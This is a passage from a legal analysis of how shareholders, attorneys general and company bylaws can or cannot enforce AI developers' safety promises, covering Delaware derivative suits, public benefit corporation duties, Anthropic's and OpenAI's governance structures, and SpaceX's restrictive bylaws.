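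## How derivative suits proceed and what they obtain

Shareholders bringing a derivative suit usually start by asking the company for its board records, because they don't yet know what the minutes say. They then try to persuade a judge that the directors can't fairly decide whether the company should sue. Until the judge agrees, the shareholders generally can't question anyone under oath or search the company's emails.

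### Getting the board's records

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect some of a company's records. A shareholder must send a written demand under oath that gives a proper purpose and describes the records sought. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder has a "credible basis" for suspecting it, a standard that Delaware courts call the lowest burden of proof in the state's law. A detailed news report that a developer had released a model without a promised test might be enough.

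A shareholder who requests company records doesn't have to show that the suspected wrongdoing would support a lawsuit. The shareholder might therefore get records about a suspected violation of the company's safety framework even if no law required the company to follow it. The public might still learn nothing, because the company can insist on reasonable confidentiality terms.

Until 2025, courts could order a company to hand over emails if its formal records were not enough for the investigation. Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025) cites a 2019 ruling against the software company Palantir. Morris James (2026), discussing a case decided under the old law, notes that even then emails were the exception.

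On 25 March 2025, Delaware's governor signed SB 21, which made several changes to the state's corporation law. It limits the company records that shareholders can inspect to a list of formal documents. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) describes two exceptions to this limit. The table applies the new rules to an AI developer.

| Type of record | What the shareholder must show | Example |
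| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed records, such as board minutes and papers for board decisions | A proper purpose that the records specifically relate to | Slides the directors saw before approving a release |
| Substitutes for certain missing records, such as minutes | Also that the substitute is necessary and essential | An email recording the decision, if nobody took minutes |
| Any other specific record | Also a compelling need, and clear and convincing evidence that the record is necessary and essential | Test logs, or messages between engineers |

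An engineer's message admitting that the team skipped a test is therefore among the hardest records to get. The shareholder has to prove that the message is essential before reading it, and may not know it exists.

Shareholders of Dayforce, a payroll software company, ran into this problem. Dayforce had told them that its executives did not discuss their future jobs with the buyer, a private equity firm, before the deal was signed. The shareholders doubted this, partly because the chief executive had announced "I'm going nowhere". For some board meetings, the company had no separate minutes of the directors' private sessions. In Mitchell's *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc* (2026), a magistrate in Delaware's Court of Chancery accepted that the suspicion was credible but refused to order the company to produce emails or notes, because the gaps in the minutes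 did not prove that other records existed. Dayforce had to hand over only the financial forecasts that its board had reviewed.

Shareholders have obtained unlisted records in two other cases, but neither involved a publicly traded company ignoring a danger. In *Moran v. UNation, Inc*, Wright (2025) granted nearly everything the shareholder wanted because the company never sent a lawyer to court. In *Albert Richards v. CNI Holdings, Inc*, Mitchell (2026) ordered extra financial records for a shareholder who needed to value shares in a private company.

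Losing access to emails would hurt most in a claim against officers, who often deal with problems in messages that never reach the board. In a claim against directors, the board's own papers matter more because they show what the directors knew. But a shareholder may not be able to get even those papers, because SB 21 covers materials the board received "in connection with actions taken by the board". If the head of safety reported a skipped test and the directors did nothing, the company could argue that the report isn't covered because the board took no action. The shareholder would then depend on the minutes, which might record only that the directors "discussed safety".

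The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the parts of SB 21 that protect certain deals involving conflicted directors or controlling shareholders in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* on 27 February 2026, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello point out in *New Day, New Rules* (2026) that the challengers did not attack the law's limits on records. The court therefore did not rule on those limits, and they remain in force.

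### Showing that the board can't judge the claim

The claim in a derivative suit belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder can ask the board to sue, but by asking, the shareholder concedes that the directors can consider the request fairly, and courts rarely overturn a refusal. Most shareholders argue instead that asking would be futile. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court told judges to ask three questions about each director:

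- Did the director get a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who got such a benefit or faces such liability?

Asking is futile if at least half the directors fail on any of these questions. On a board of nine, the shareholder needs five.

The shareholder in the *Zuckerberg* case, a union pension fund, lost. It wanted Facebook's directors to repay what the company had spent on an earlier lawsuit over a plan to issue new shares. But the company's charter excused directors from paying damages for carelessness, so accusing them of it did not make them likely to be liable.

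A safety case would normally depend on the second question, since few directors profit personally from a skipped test. The shareholder would need specific facts suggesting that at least half the board had acted in bad faith. Bad faith is also the hardest part of a Caremark claim to show, so the ruling on futility often decides whether the case can continue.

Judges ask whether the directors in office when the shareholder sues could evaluate the claim fairly. Albert Richards, the CNI shareholder, first sued in California over a merger, and the company replied that three new directors had joined its board. The court told him to explain why the new directors couldn't do so. When he asked for documents that might help, CNI objected that he should make a Section 220 demand instead. A developer that replaced most of its board after an accident could put its shareholders in the same position, and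 SB 21 has made Section 220 demands less useful.

SB 21 also makes it harder to challenge directors' independence. It presumes that directors of a listed company are disinterested if they meet the stock exchange's independence standards and are not parties to the disputed transaction. In June 2026 the Court of Chancery applied this presumption to the futility test in *Ayers v. Foley*, as Ra explains in *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144* (2026). A shareholder who thinks directors are too close to the company's founder now needs "substantial and particularized facts" about a material relationship. The presumption may matter less in a safety case, where the main issue is usually the directors' own liability.

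SpaceX's shareholders have a further obstacle, because Texas lets companies reserve derivative suits for larger shareholders.

Even after a shareholder proves futility, the board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate the claim and ask the judge to end the case. The judge checks the committee's independence and its reasons, and may also consider whether ending the case is good for the company. If the case continues, the two sides exchange internal documents, and the shareholder may see the engineers' messages.

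### The trial of Meta's directors

Meta's shareholders got further than anyone had before with a Caremark claim. Karen Sbriglio filed the first complaint on 25 April 2018, shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*. Facebook resisted a Section 220 demand for its records, arguing that the shareholders had no credible basis to suspect its directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the shareholders in 2019 (*In re Facebook, Inc. Section 220 Litigation*).

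In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users by failing to keep its privacy promises. Facebook settled and accepted an order, finalized in 2012, that required it to get users' permission before sharing their data in certain ways. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion fine for violating that order. In the derivative suit, shareholders wanted Mark Zuckerberg and other directors to repay the company for the fine and related costs. They also alleged that the board had agreed to the 2019 settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

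A derivative suit can therefore help enforce a company's promise, but in this case a regulator first had to turn the promise into a binding order.

The trial began on 16 July 2025 and was supposed to last eight days. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* reports that Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel were expected to testify. The parties settled after one day of testimony, before any of the four took the stand.

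The judge approved the $190 million settlement in April 2026. The shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), so the company recovered less than 3% of that. As in the Boeing directors' settlement, insurers pay the company, so the directors pay nothing themselves. The settlement also ended the case without a ruling on whether the directors acted in bad faith.

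Insurance Journal reported that Meta also agreed to monitor privacy more closely, make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct for directors. The protection for employees could be the most useful change, since outsiders often learn about this kind of misconduct only when an employee speaks up.

### Alphabet's $500 million commitment

In 2025, Alphabet settled a derivative suit in which shareholders accused directors and executives of letting Google break competition law. The company agreed to spend at least $500 million over ten years on compliance and oversight, create a board committee for risk and compliance, and keep or adopt other internal reforms. The directors did not have to pay damages.

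The $500 million figure is misleading. Before approving the deal, Judge Rita Lin asked how much Alphabet would have spent anyway. Her *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) points out that the company had not promised to spend an "additional" $500 million. At a hearing that July, she compared the deal to promising her son an allowance of at least $15 when he already gets $20.

Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, replied that the company had spent $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024 on a project to centralise its compliance work. At the 2024 rate, that project would cost $500 million in less than seven years, and it covered only part of Alphabet's compliance costs. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), Lin concluded that Alphabet would probably spend far more than $500 million anyway,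 and Feldman agreed with her account of the deal.

Lin also doubted that the lawsuit had produced most of the reforms, because Alphabet had begun many of them while regulators were investigating it. Feldman answered that Alphabet had shaped the reforms with the lawsuit in mind. He warned that if judges gave shareholders no credit for early reforms, the shareholders' lawyers would tell companies to delay reforms until they had settled. His point about incentives is fair, but it doesn't show that the reforms would not have happened without the suit.

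The main gain from the Alphabet suit was a separate board committee for compliance, which the shareholders' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, had spent about a year and a half negotiating. The audit committee had previously handled compliance, but Coughlin said it was more concerned with the accounts. Board minutes obtained under Section 220 recorded warnings about competition law but no action by the directors, and Coughlin said other problems had never reached the board. Feldman said Alphabet would not have agreed to the committee without the lawsuit.

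A similar committee for AI safety would make it easier for directors to show in later lawsuits that they had a system for hearing about safety. But the directors would also receive more warnings, and ignoring them would be riskier. Coughlin suggested that technology companies may have avoided such committees for this reason.

### Who checks that a company keeps its settlement

Lin gave final approval on 30 September 2025 and entered judgment in October. Her court can still enforce the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). But judges don't usually inspect a company on their own initiative, so someone has to notice a breach and complain.

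Alphabet's own staff will track the spending, as they did after a 2019 suit in which it promised to spend $310 million over ten years. The shareholders' lawyers know the settlement best, but they have little financial reason to keep checking now that the case is over. Lin awarded them $37 million of the $80 million they asked for in fees, as Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation* reports. Another shareholder could request the new committee's minutes under Section 220, but would first need a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. An FTC order that requires regular outside assessments gives much better assurance.

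Negotiated changes could still come closer than damages to enforcing a safety promise, because damages would only make someone pay after the harm was done. A settlement could require a developer to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, send the results to a board committee and let an outside auditor confirm them. If the developer skipped a test, the shareholders could ask the judge to order the developer to run it.

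Alphabet's settlement is weaker than that because it mainly ensures that directors hear about compliance problems. As Lin noticed, the complaint accused the board of ignoring warnings, but the settlement seemed designed to deliver more of them. An AI developer's safety committee could similarly hear that a test was missing and approve the release anyway.

### The 2026 suits against Alphabet's board

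Alphabet's directors face two more derivative suits, one of them about AI. Phil Rosen, a shareholder, filed the AI suit in a California federal court on 11 November 2026 against Sundar Pichai, Larry Page, Sergey Brin and ten other directors and executives. He alleges that they let Google train its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors that it was developing "responsible AI".

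*Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) lists three claims: breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment, and misleading statements in the proxy documents that shareholders receive before they vote. Rosen wants damages, the return of executives' pay, and court-ordered changes to how the board oversees copyright and biometric privacy. Alphabet had not responded by 29 November.

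The phrase "responsible AI" is probably too vague to support much of the case by itself. Rosen mainly argues that the directors adopted an "unlawful business strategy", and he relies on suits others have filed against Google. In one, brought under Illinois's biometric privacy law (BIPA), voice professionals allege that Google extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech (Loevy, *Google BIPA Complaint*, 2026).

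The directors learned from those suits that Google might be breaking the law, but a lawsuit is only an accusation. The directors can answer that they honestly believed the training was legal, especially if Google's lawyers advised them that it was. They can also argue that Alphabet's losses are uncertain until courts decide what it owes the creators.

Rosen also claims that hidden legal risks inflated Alphabet's share price, so the company overpaid when it bought back $169.6 billion of its own shares between April 2023 and November 2025, at an average of about $148 a share. The shares traded far above that by the end of the period, so he would need to show that they would have been cheaper when Alphabet bought them if investors had known about the risks.

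Rosen may be pursuing a broader campaign. The same law firm, Bottini & Bottini, also filed a derivative suit for him against Apple's directors (*Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, 2026, cover page).

In the other suit, which concerns privacy, the Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring years of warnings about illegal location tracking, children's data on YouTube and misleading statements about Chrome's Incognito mode. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026) reported the filing in September, when the case was at an early stage.

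The losses the pension fund cites include the $350 million that Alphabet paid investors over the Google+ bug. A derivative suit can follow a securities class action in this way. Investors first made the company pay for misleading them, and the fund now wants to hold the directors responsible for that cost. If a developer paid investors because it had lied about a safety test, its shareholders could try to hold its directors responsible too, but they would have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

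The fund also alleges that Google broke promises to protect location data related to reproductive health. In 2022 Google said it would delete records of users' visits to places such as abortion clinics. This allegation is the closest in either suit to a broken safety promise, but most of the fund's case rests on fines, settlements and alleged violations of privacy law. The allegation will help the fund most if it can show that Google illegally deceived its users and that the directors knew.

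### Chatbots that harm children

Shareholders who sued directors over chatbots that harm children could rely on laws as well as company promises. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs. Operators must have a protocol for preventing these chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. They have extra duties when they know a user is a minor.

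A board that knew the company had no such protocol and did nothing would be letting it break the law. Shareholders would have a harder case if the company had a protocol but had also promised parents that a trained person would review every alarming conversation, then quietly stopped the reviews. SB 243 doesn't require such reviews, so the shareholders would have to show that the directors knew the company was deceiving parents. An email telling the directors "we stopped the reviews in March, but the website still promises them" could prove it, but SB 21 makes that email very hard to get before suing.

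## Public benefit corporations and who can enforce their mission

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider people other than shareholders. This duty offers limited help in enforcing a safety promise, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a minimum holding sue over it and protects almost any decision that directors make honestly and on good information.

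### The duty to balance

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may protect the public only as a way of doing so. Sections 362 and 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter instead require a public benefit corporation's board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit.

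Neither section explains how much each interest should count. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that a board could give profit a third of the weight, or only a fifth. They also think Anthropic's directors could always choose to put investors first.

Under Section 365(b), a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed, had no personal interest in it, and did not decide something "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

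Suppose Anthropic's safety team tells the board that a biological-weapons test of a new model will take six more weeks. The directors read the team's report, hear that a rival will launch within days, and vote to release the model without the test. The directors were informed, and some sensible people would have agreed with them, so a shareholder who called the decision reckless would have a weaker case than if the directors had never asked what the test was for.

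Even a shareholder who won would probably get no damages. Under Section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance interests properly has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the charter says otherwise. The usual charter clause excusing directors from damages for carelessness therefore covers the failure. The shareholder could still ask the court to block the decision, but would have to pay lawyers without the prospect of a large recovery.

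The protection covers only balancing decisions, so it would not stop a Caremark claim against directors who knowingly let the company break SB 53.

The people a public benefit is supposed to help can't sue to enforce it, because under Section 365(b) directors owe them no duty based on their interest in it. Anthropic's stated benefit is for humanity, but a person harmed by one of its models would have to rely on some other law.

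Section 366 may help investors because it requires the company to give shareholders, at least every two years, a statement of its objectives for the public benefit and "objective factual information" about whether it met them. If Anthropic's statement reported that the company had tested every model when it had not, investors would have a specific false statement to sue over under Rule 10b-5.

### How many shares a plaintiff needs

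Section 367 lets shareholders of a private company sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. In a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The table applies these rules to a company worth $1 trillion.

| Company | Minimum holding | Share of the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private | $20 billion | 2% |
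| Listed | $2 million | 0.0002% |

Listing therefore makes the minimum holding 10,000 times smaller. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, so about 22,500 shares would have been enough. Shareholders can also pool their holdings, so a thousand people with $2,000 each would qualify.

Before Anthropic listed, even a co-founder might not have owned enough stock to sue alone. Fried and Reiter cite an estimate from February 2026 that each of the seven co-founders owned about $7 billion of a company worth $380 billion. The minimum stake required to sue was then $7.6 billion, so a co-founder who objected to a safety decision would have needed another shareholder to join the suit.

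An older version of the section, Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits. The current text also covers "any other type of action", so a shareholder can't avoid the ownership minimum by suing directly. The usual conditions for derivative suits still apply, so an advocacy group that bought $2 million of Anthropic shares today could bring a derivative suit only over decisions made after the purchase.

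### The first court ruling

Delaware created public benefit corporations in 2013, and nearly two dozen now trade publicly or plan to, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. No Delaware court had ruled on their directors' duties until 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, a case about a student lender's emergency financing.

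MPower Financing was about to break a promise to its creditors to keep a minimum amount of cash. Two of its lenders, which also owned about a quarter of its shares, offered roughly $28 million on terms that let them convert their debt into shares. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that the deal could cut the other shareholders' stake from 74.5% to 15%. A committee of three directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers and approved the deal. Some shareholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder.

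Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price reasonably available when they sell control of it. Cook held that this rule can't bind directors of a public benefit corporation, because they have to balance price against other interests. An AI developer's board could therefore turn down the highest bidder if it thought that bidder would abandon the company's safety work. Cook left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than other decisions.

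He dismissed the suit under Section 365(b). The shareholders had conceded that the committee members had no personal interest in the deal, and their complaint challenged only the search for a better price. According to Sidley, the shareholders needed to show that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) similarly stress in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the plaintiffs did not challenge the committee's balancing as a whole.

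Taken literally, that requirement would defeat most safety suits. A shareholder would have to show that the board was uninformed about both safety and profit, and boards are rarely uninformed about profit. A later judge might read the ruling less strictly, since a board that studied revenue forecasts but knew nothing about a model's dangers could hardly have balanced profit against safety.

Cook also treated the "sound judgment" test as a question of waste, meaning whether the company received essentially nothing in return. A developer that skips a safety test to launch early receives revenue from the launch, so the waste standard would almost never help a shareholder who objects. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, compare Section 365(b) to the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to directors' honest and informed decisions.

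The court repeatedly noted that the shareholders had not obtained the company's records before suing, according to Akerman. Board minutes would matter even more in a safety case, where outsiders have no share price or rival offer to compare with the directors' decision. Law firms are now advising boards to record how they considered each interest, so future minutes will probably contain a paragraph on safety even if the directors discussed it only briefly.

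### Who at Anthropic could sue

Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
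| N | Strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | The co-founders' company | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the clearest responsibility for the mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. But that independence probably prevents the trust from suing under Section 367. Its Class T shares are few and carry no right to dividends, so they are unlikely to be worth $2 million or make up 2% of all shares. The trust can replace the directors it elects, which would be quicker than suing them.

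The trust may not want a confrontation over safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In April 2026, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, was one of the four directors the trust had elected. A trustee who believed management was cutting corners would rely partly on management to fix the problem.

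Each co-founder owns far more than $2 million in shares, but the co-founders run the company and would be suing over decisions they had made or accepted. A co-founder who resigned in protest would be a much more plausible plaintiff. Under the terms Lichtenberg describes, the founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

Business partners could easily meet the minimum. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic shares in November, 500 times the required amount. Google bought about $10 billion. But both companies benefit when Anthropic trains and sells more models, so they have little reason to ask a court to slow it down. Zinner notes that Broadcom has also offered to lend Anthropic money to pay for the equipment.

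Pension funds often lead investor lawsuits, and many could meet the minimum. Their lawyers would probably prefer a securities class action, which can pay damages to investors and large fees to lawyers. A balancing claim offers neither unless the directors had a conflict of interest.

Current or former employees are the people most likely to have both enough shares and a reason to sue over safety. Several Anthropic researchers publicly criticised the race towards superintelligence in September, and a small group of long-serving employees could plausibly together own $2 million of shares. They would also know what to ask for in a request for board records. But current employees would risk their jobs, and the safe harbour would protect any board that had listened to their objections and overruled them.

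Under the original terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, groups of shareholders who had held enough shares for long enough could enforce the trust's arrangements, and a supermajority of shareholders could amend them without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, calls this amendment power a "failsafe" that protects shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the trust's survival depends largely on the managers it is supposed to supervise.

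### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

State attorneys general have a power over OpenAI that they do not have over Anthropic, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and attorneys general supervise nonprofits to make sure they pursue their stated purposes. Delaware's attorney general has authority because OpenAI was incorporated there, and California's because OpenAI has significant operations there.

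In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have made the nonprofit a large shareholder without control. It dropped the proposal to end the nonprofit's control after talks with the two attorneys general. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, in which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation received 26% of the shares, a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough, and the power to appoint every director. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

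The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions. Fried and Reiter describe the main safety terms:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission and may not consider profit.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair must not sit on the company's board.
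- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

These terms require OpenAI to have a committee with strong powers but don't list required tests. The attorneys general can act on the terms without owning shares or waiting for the share price to fall. If the committee did nothing after learning that OpenAI had skipped a promised test of a model, the attorneys general could apparently intervene. Fried and Reiter doubt that they would have "the will, the means or the political clout" to do so effectively.

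OpenAI's decision to put the rule about ignoring profit in its charter may also help shareholders. Anthropic's directors must balance safety against profit, so they can defend a risky release by saying they weighed both, a defense OpenAI's directors could not use. If minutes showed that OpenAI's directors had skipped a safety test to protect revenue, a shareholder could argue that they had knowingly violated the charter.

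Such a claim might also avoid Section 367, which applies only to suits over the balancing duty. OpenAI would argue that its charter presents the safety rule as the result of the board's balancing, so the 2% ownership minimum still applies. No court has decided this. The answer matters a great deal while OpenAI is private, because Microsoft and the foundation are among the few holders that clearly own 2%. Microsoft has a large commercial interest in OpenAI's products, and the foundation can replace the directors instead of suing.

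The charter protects directors mainly when they are cautious. It states that directors are not liable for following the safety rule, so an investor who lost money because the board held back a dangerous model would have almost no case. Directors who ignored the rule would not have that protection.

In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made a public offering difficult. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, but Fried thought this mattered little because the safety terms remained.

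### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded the OpenAI nonprofit and was one of its main early donors, but he was not a shareholder. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to hold the organization to its original mission, arguing that they had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he had given the money. A federal jury in California ruled against him on 18 May 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the amount at stake at $150 billion.

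Musk sued over promises made to him as a donor and co-founder of a charity, so his case did not test the law on public benefit corporations. A shareholder in OpenAI Group PBC would rely on the company's charter and the directors' duties under Delaware law. Musk also owned a competing AI company, so winning could have helped his business as well as OpenAI's mission.

According to Gioino, former board members testified at the trial that Altman had misled them. So even if a suit fails, the public and other potential plaintiffs can learn something from it about how a developer makes decisions.

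### Whether mission guardians backfire

Since shareholders can rarely enforce the mission in court, Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on people inside their governance structures to protect it. These people, whom Fried and Reiter call "guardians," choose their own successors and can override investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can harm both investors and the mission, and they know of only three companies that have tried this arrangement in a business where investors' interests and the mission sharply conflict.

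When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and the dispute led to years of litigation. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, against the board's wishes.

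Fried and Reiter's other example of failure is OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired Altman, apparently in part because they did not trust him on safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board, and some safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that the attempt to remove Altman may have made OpenAI less safe.

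The paper, written in May 2026 before the registration statement was public, describes Anthropic's version as less risky because shareholders can remove the trust. Now that the founders have a majority of the general vote, outside investors have much less control over whether to remove it than the paper suggests.

The more common criticism is that guardians will do too little. Many scholars expect this because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this could also happen, and cite a report that in February 2026 Anthropic relaxed its promise to pause work on a model it considered dangerous. It would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

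*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an earlier article, instead blames the Ben & Jerry's dispute on a parent company that nobody could restrain, and argues for stronger legal duties to protect a subsidiary's mission. On that view, Ben & Jerry's board failed because it had too little power.

The evidence consists of two failures with very different causes, so it can't settle this. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman but still lost, because his employees could take their skills elsewhere. This suggests that a court order enforcing a safety promise might also achieve less than its supporters hope if the staff opposed it. But the episode doesn't show that OpenAI would have become safer if the directors had left Altman alone. Fried himself accepts that a structure like Anthropic's could work, and told Gioino that others might copy it if it lasted 10 or 15 years.

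### Suing to weaken a promise

A shareholder's right to sue under Section 367 doesn't depend on what they want the company to do. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety has the same right to sue as one who thinks it spends too little, because the board must also balance shareholders' financial interests. The MPower shareholders, for example, complained that directors had neglected their financial interests.

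Suppose Anthropic finds a dangerous capability in a new model and delays it for four months, as its published policy requires. Some of the company's largest customers move to a rival, and Anthropic's shares fall from $90 to $75. An investor with 25,000 shares sues, claiming that the board treated the policy as binding and never considered what the delay would cost. The investor wants either a court order making the board reconsider or a settlement requiring the finance committee to approve future delays.

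This investor would probably lose. The holding fell in value from $2.25 million to $1.875 million, so the investor would first have to find another shareholder to join the suit. The board could then show that it had read the safety team's findings and the revenue forecasts before choosing to delay the release. Section 365(b) protects that choice just as it would have protected a decision to release the model.

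Investors are still more likely to want a weaker promise than a stricter one, because a delay costs them money immediately and a skipped test may never cause visible harm. Axios suggested before the offering that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. An investor who expected the share price to rise if Anthropic became more commercial would have a financial reason to press for that change.

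The balancing duty therefore does more to protect directors who want to keep a safety promise than to force reluctant directors to keep one. Alphabet's board would have to defend a costly delay as good for shareholders in the long run, while Anthropic's board could defend it as good for the public even if shareholders never recovered the money.

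## Company rules that keep investors out of court

A person who owns one Anthropic share can usually bring an ordinary derivative suit against its directors, but a suit over its public benefit mission requires owning $2 million of shares. At SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, any derivative suit requires owning about $53 billion of shares. SpaceX's bylaws also ban class actions and jury trials and require private arbitration for some claims. Barry, Moore and Hernandez write in *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* that these appear to be the most aggressive set of such rules any major US public company has adopted.

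Bylaws are a company's internal rules, and courts treat them as a contract between the company and its shareholders. If SpaceX's bylaws are valid, they apply even to small investors who never read them.

### What SpaceX's bylaws require

SpaceX restated its bylaws for its June 2026 listing. The new bylaws cover disputes between shareholders and the company, its directors and officers, Elon Musk as its controlling shareholder, and the banks that sold the shares. They apply to claims about directors' duties and state or federal securities law, so they would cover almost any investor suit over a safety promise.

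Shareholders must first go to the Texas Business Court, a specialist state court that opened in September 2024. They must arbitrate only if a court rules, in a final, unappealable judgment, that the Business Court can't hear the dispute. Arbitration takes place in Houston, before one arbitrator for claims of $5 million or less and three for larger claims. If a court also strikes down the arbitration requirement, the case goes to the federal court in Houston or, failing that, to a local state court.

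The ban on class actions applies at every stage. Shareholders can't combine their cases either, although SpaceX can ask to combine them. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, notes that consumer contracts usually ban class actions only as part of an arbitration clause, and suggests that SpaceX's broader ban could matter more than the arbitration.

Companies usually choose arbitration because it is quick and informal, but SpaceX's version closely resembles a federal lawsuit. Arbitrators must follow the Texas rules of evidence, give written reasons, and apply the 1995 Act's limits on demands for internal records. Law professor Mohsen Manesh argues in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that SpaceX left out only one feature of federal litigation, the class action.

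SpaceX also wants courts to be able to correct arbitrators' legal errors, but this may not work. The Federal Arbitration Act lets courts overturn awards only on narrow grounds, and the US Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) that the parties can't agree to wider ones. Texas law lets parties agree to wider grounds, so SpaceX chose the Texas Arbitration Act. But federal courts would hear challenges to awards in federal fraud claims, and Manesh considers it unsettled which law they would apply.

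A separate bylaw requires shareholders to own 3% of the company before they bring a derivative suit. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offering price, so 3% was about $53 billion. Barry and colleagues think the rule effectively leaves Musk as the only person who can sue. That may be slightly too strong, because Tesla, which adopted a 3% rule under the same Texas law in May 2025, lets shareholders reach the threshold as a group. If SpaceX's shareholders can do the same, it would take, for example, 530 funds with $100 million of shares each.

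### Three claims over one safety promise

Suppose SpaceX had said in its IPO prospectus that xAI tested every model before release, and repeated this in a quarterly report in August. Suppose also that xAI had skipped the tests on its newest model, that the directors knew, and that the shares fell when this came out. The table compares where investors would take their claims with where investors in a listed Delaware company usually would.

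| Claim | Typical Delaware company | SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud, under Rule 10b-5 | Federal court, as a class | Arbitration, one investor at a time |
| False prospectus, under Section 11 | Federal or state court, as a class | Texas Business Court, one investor at a time |
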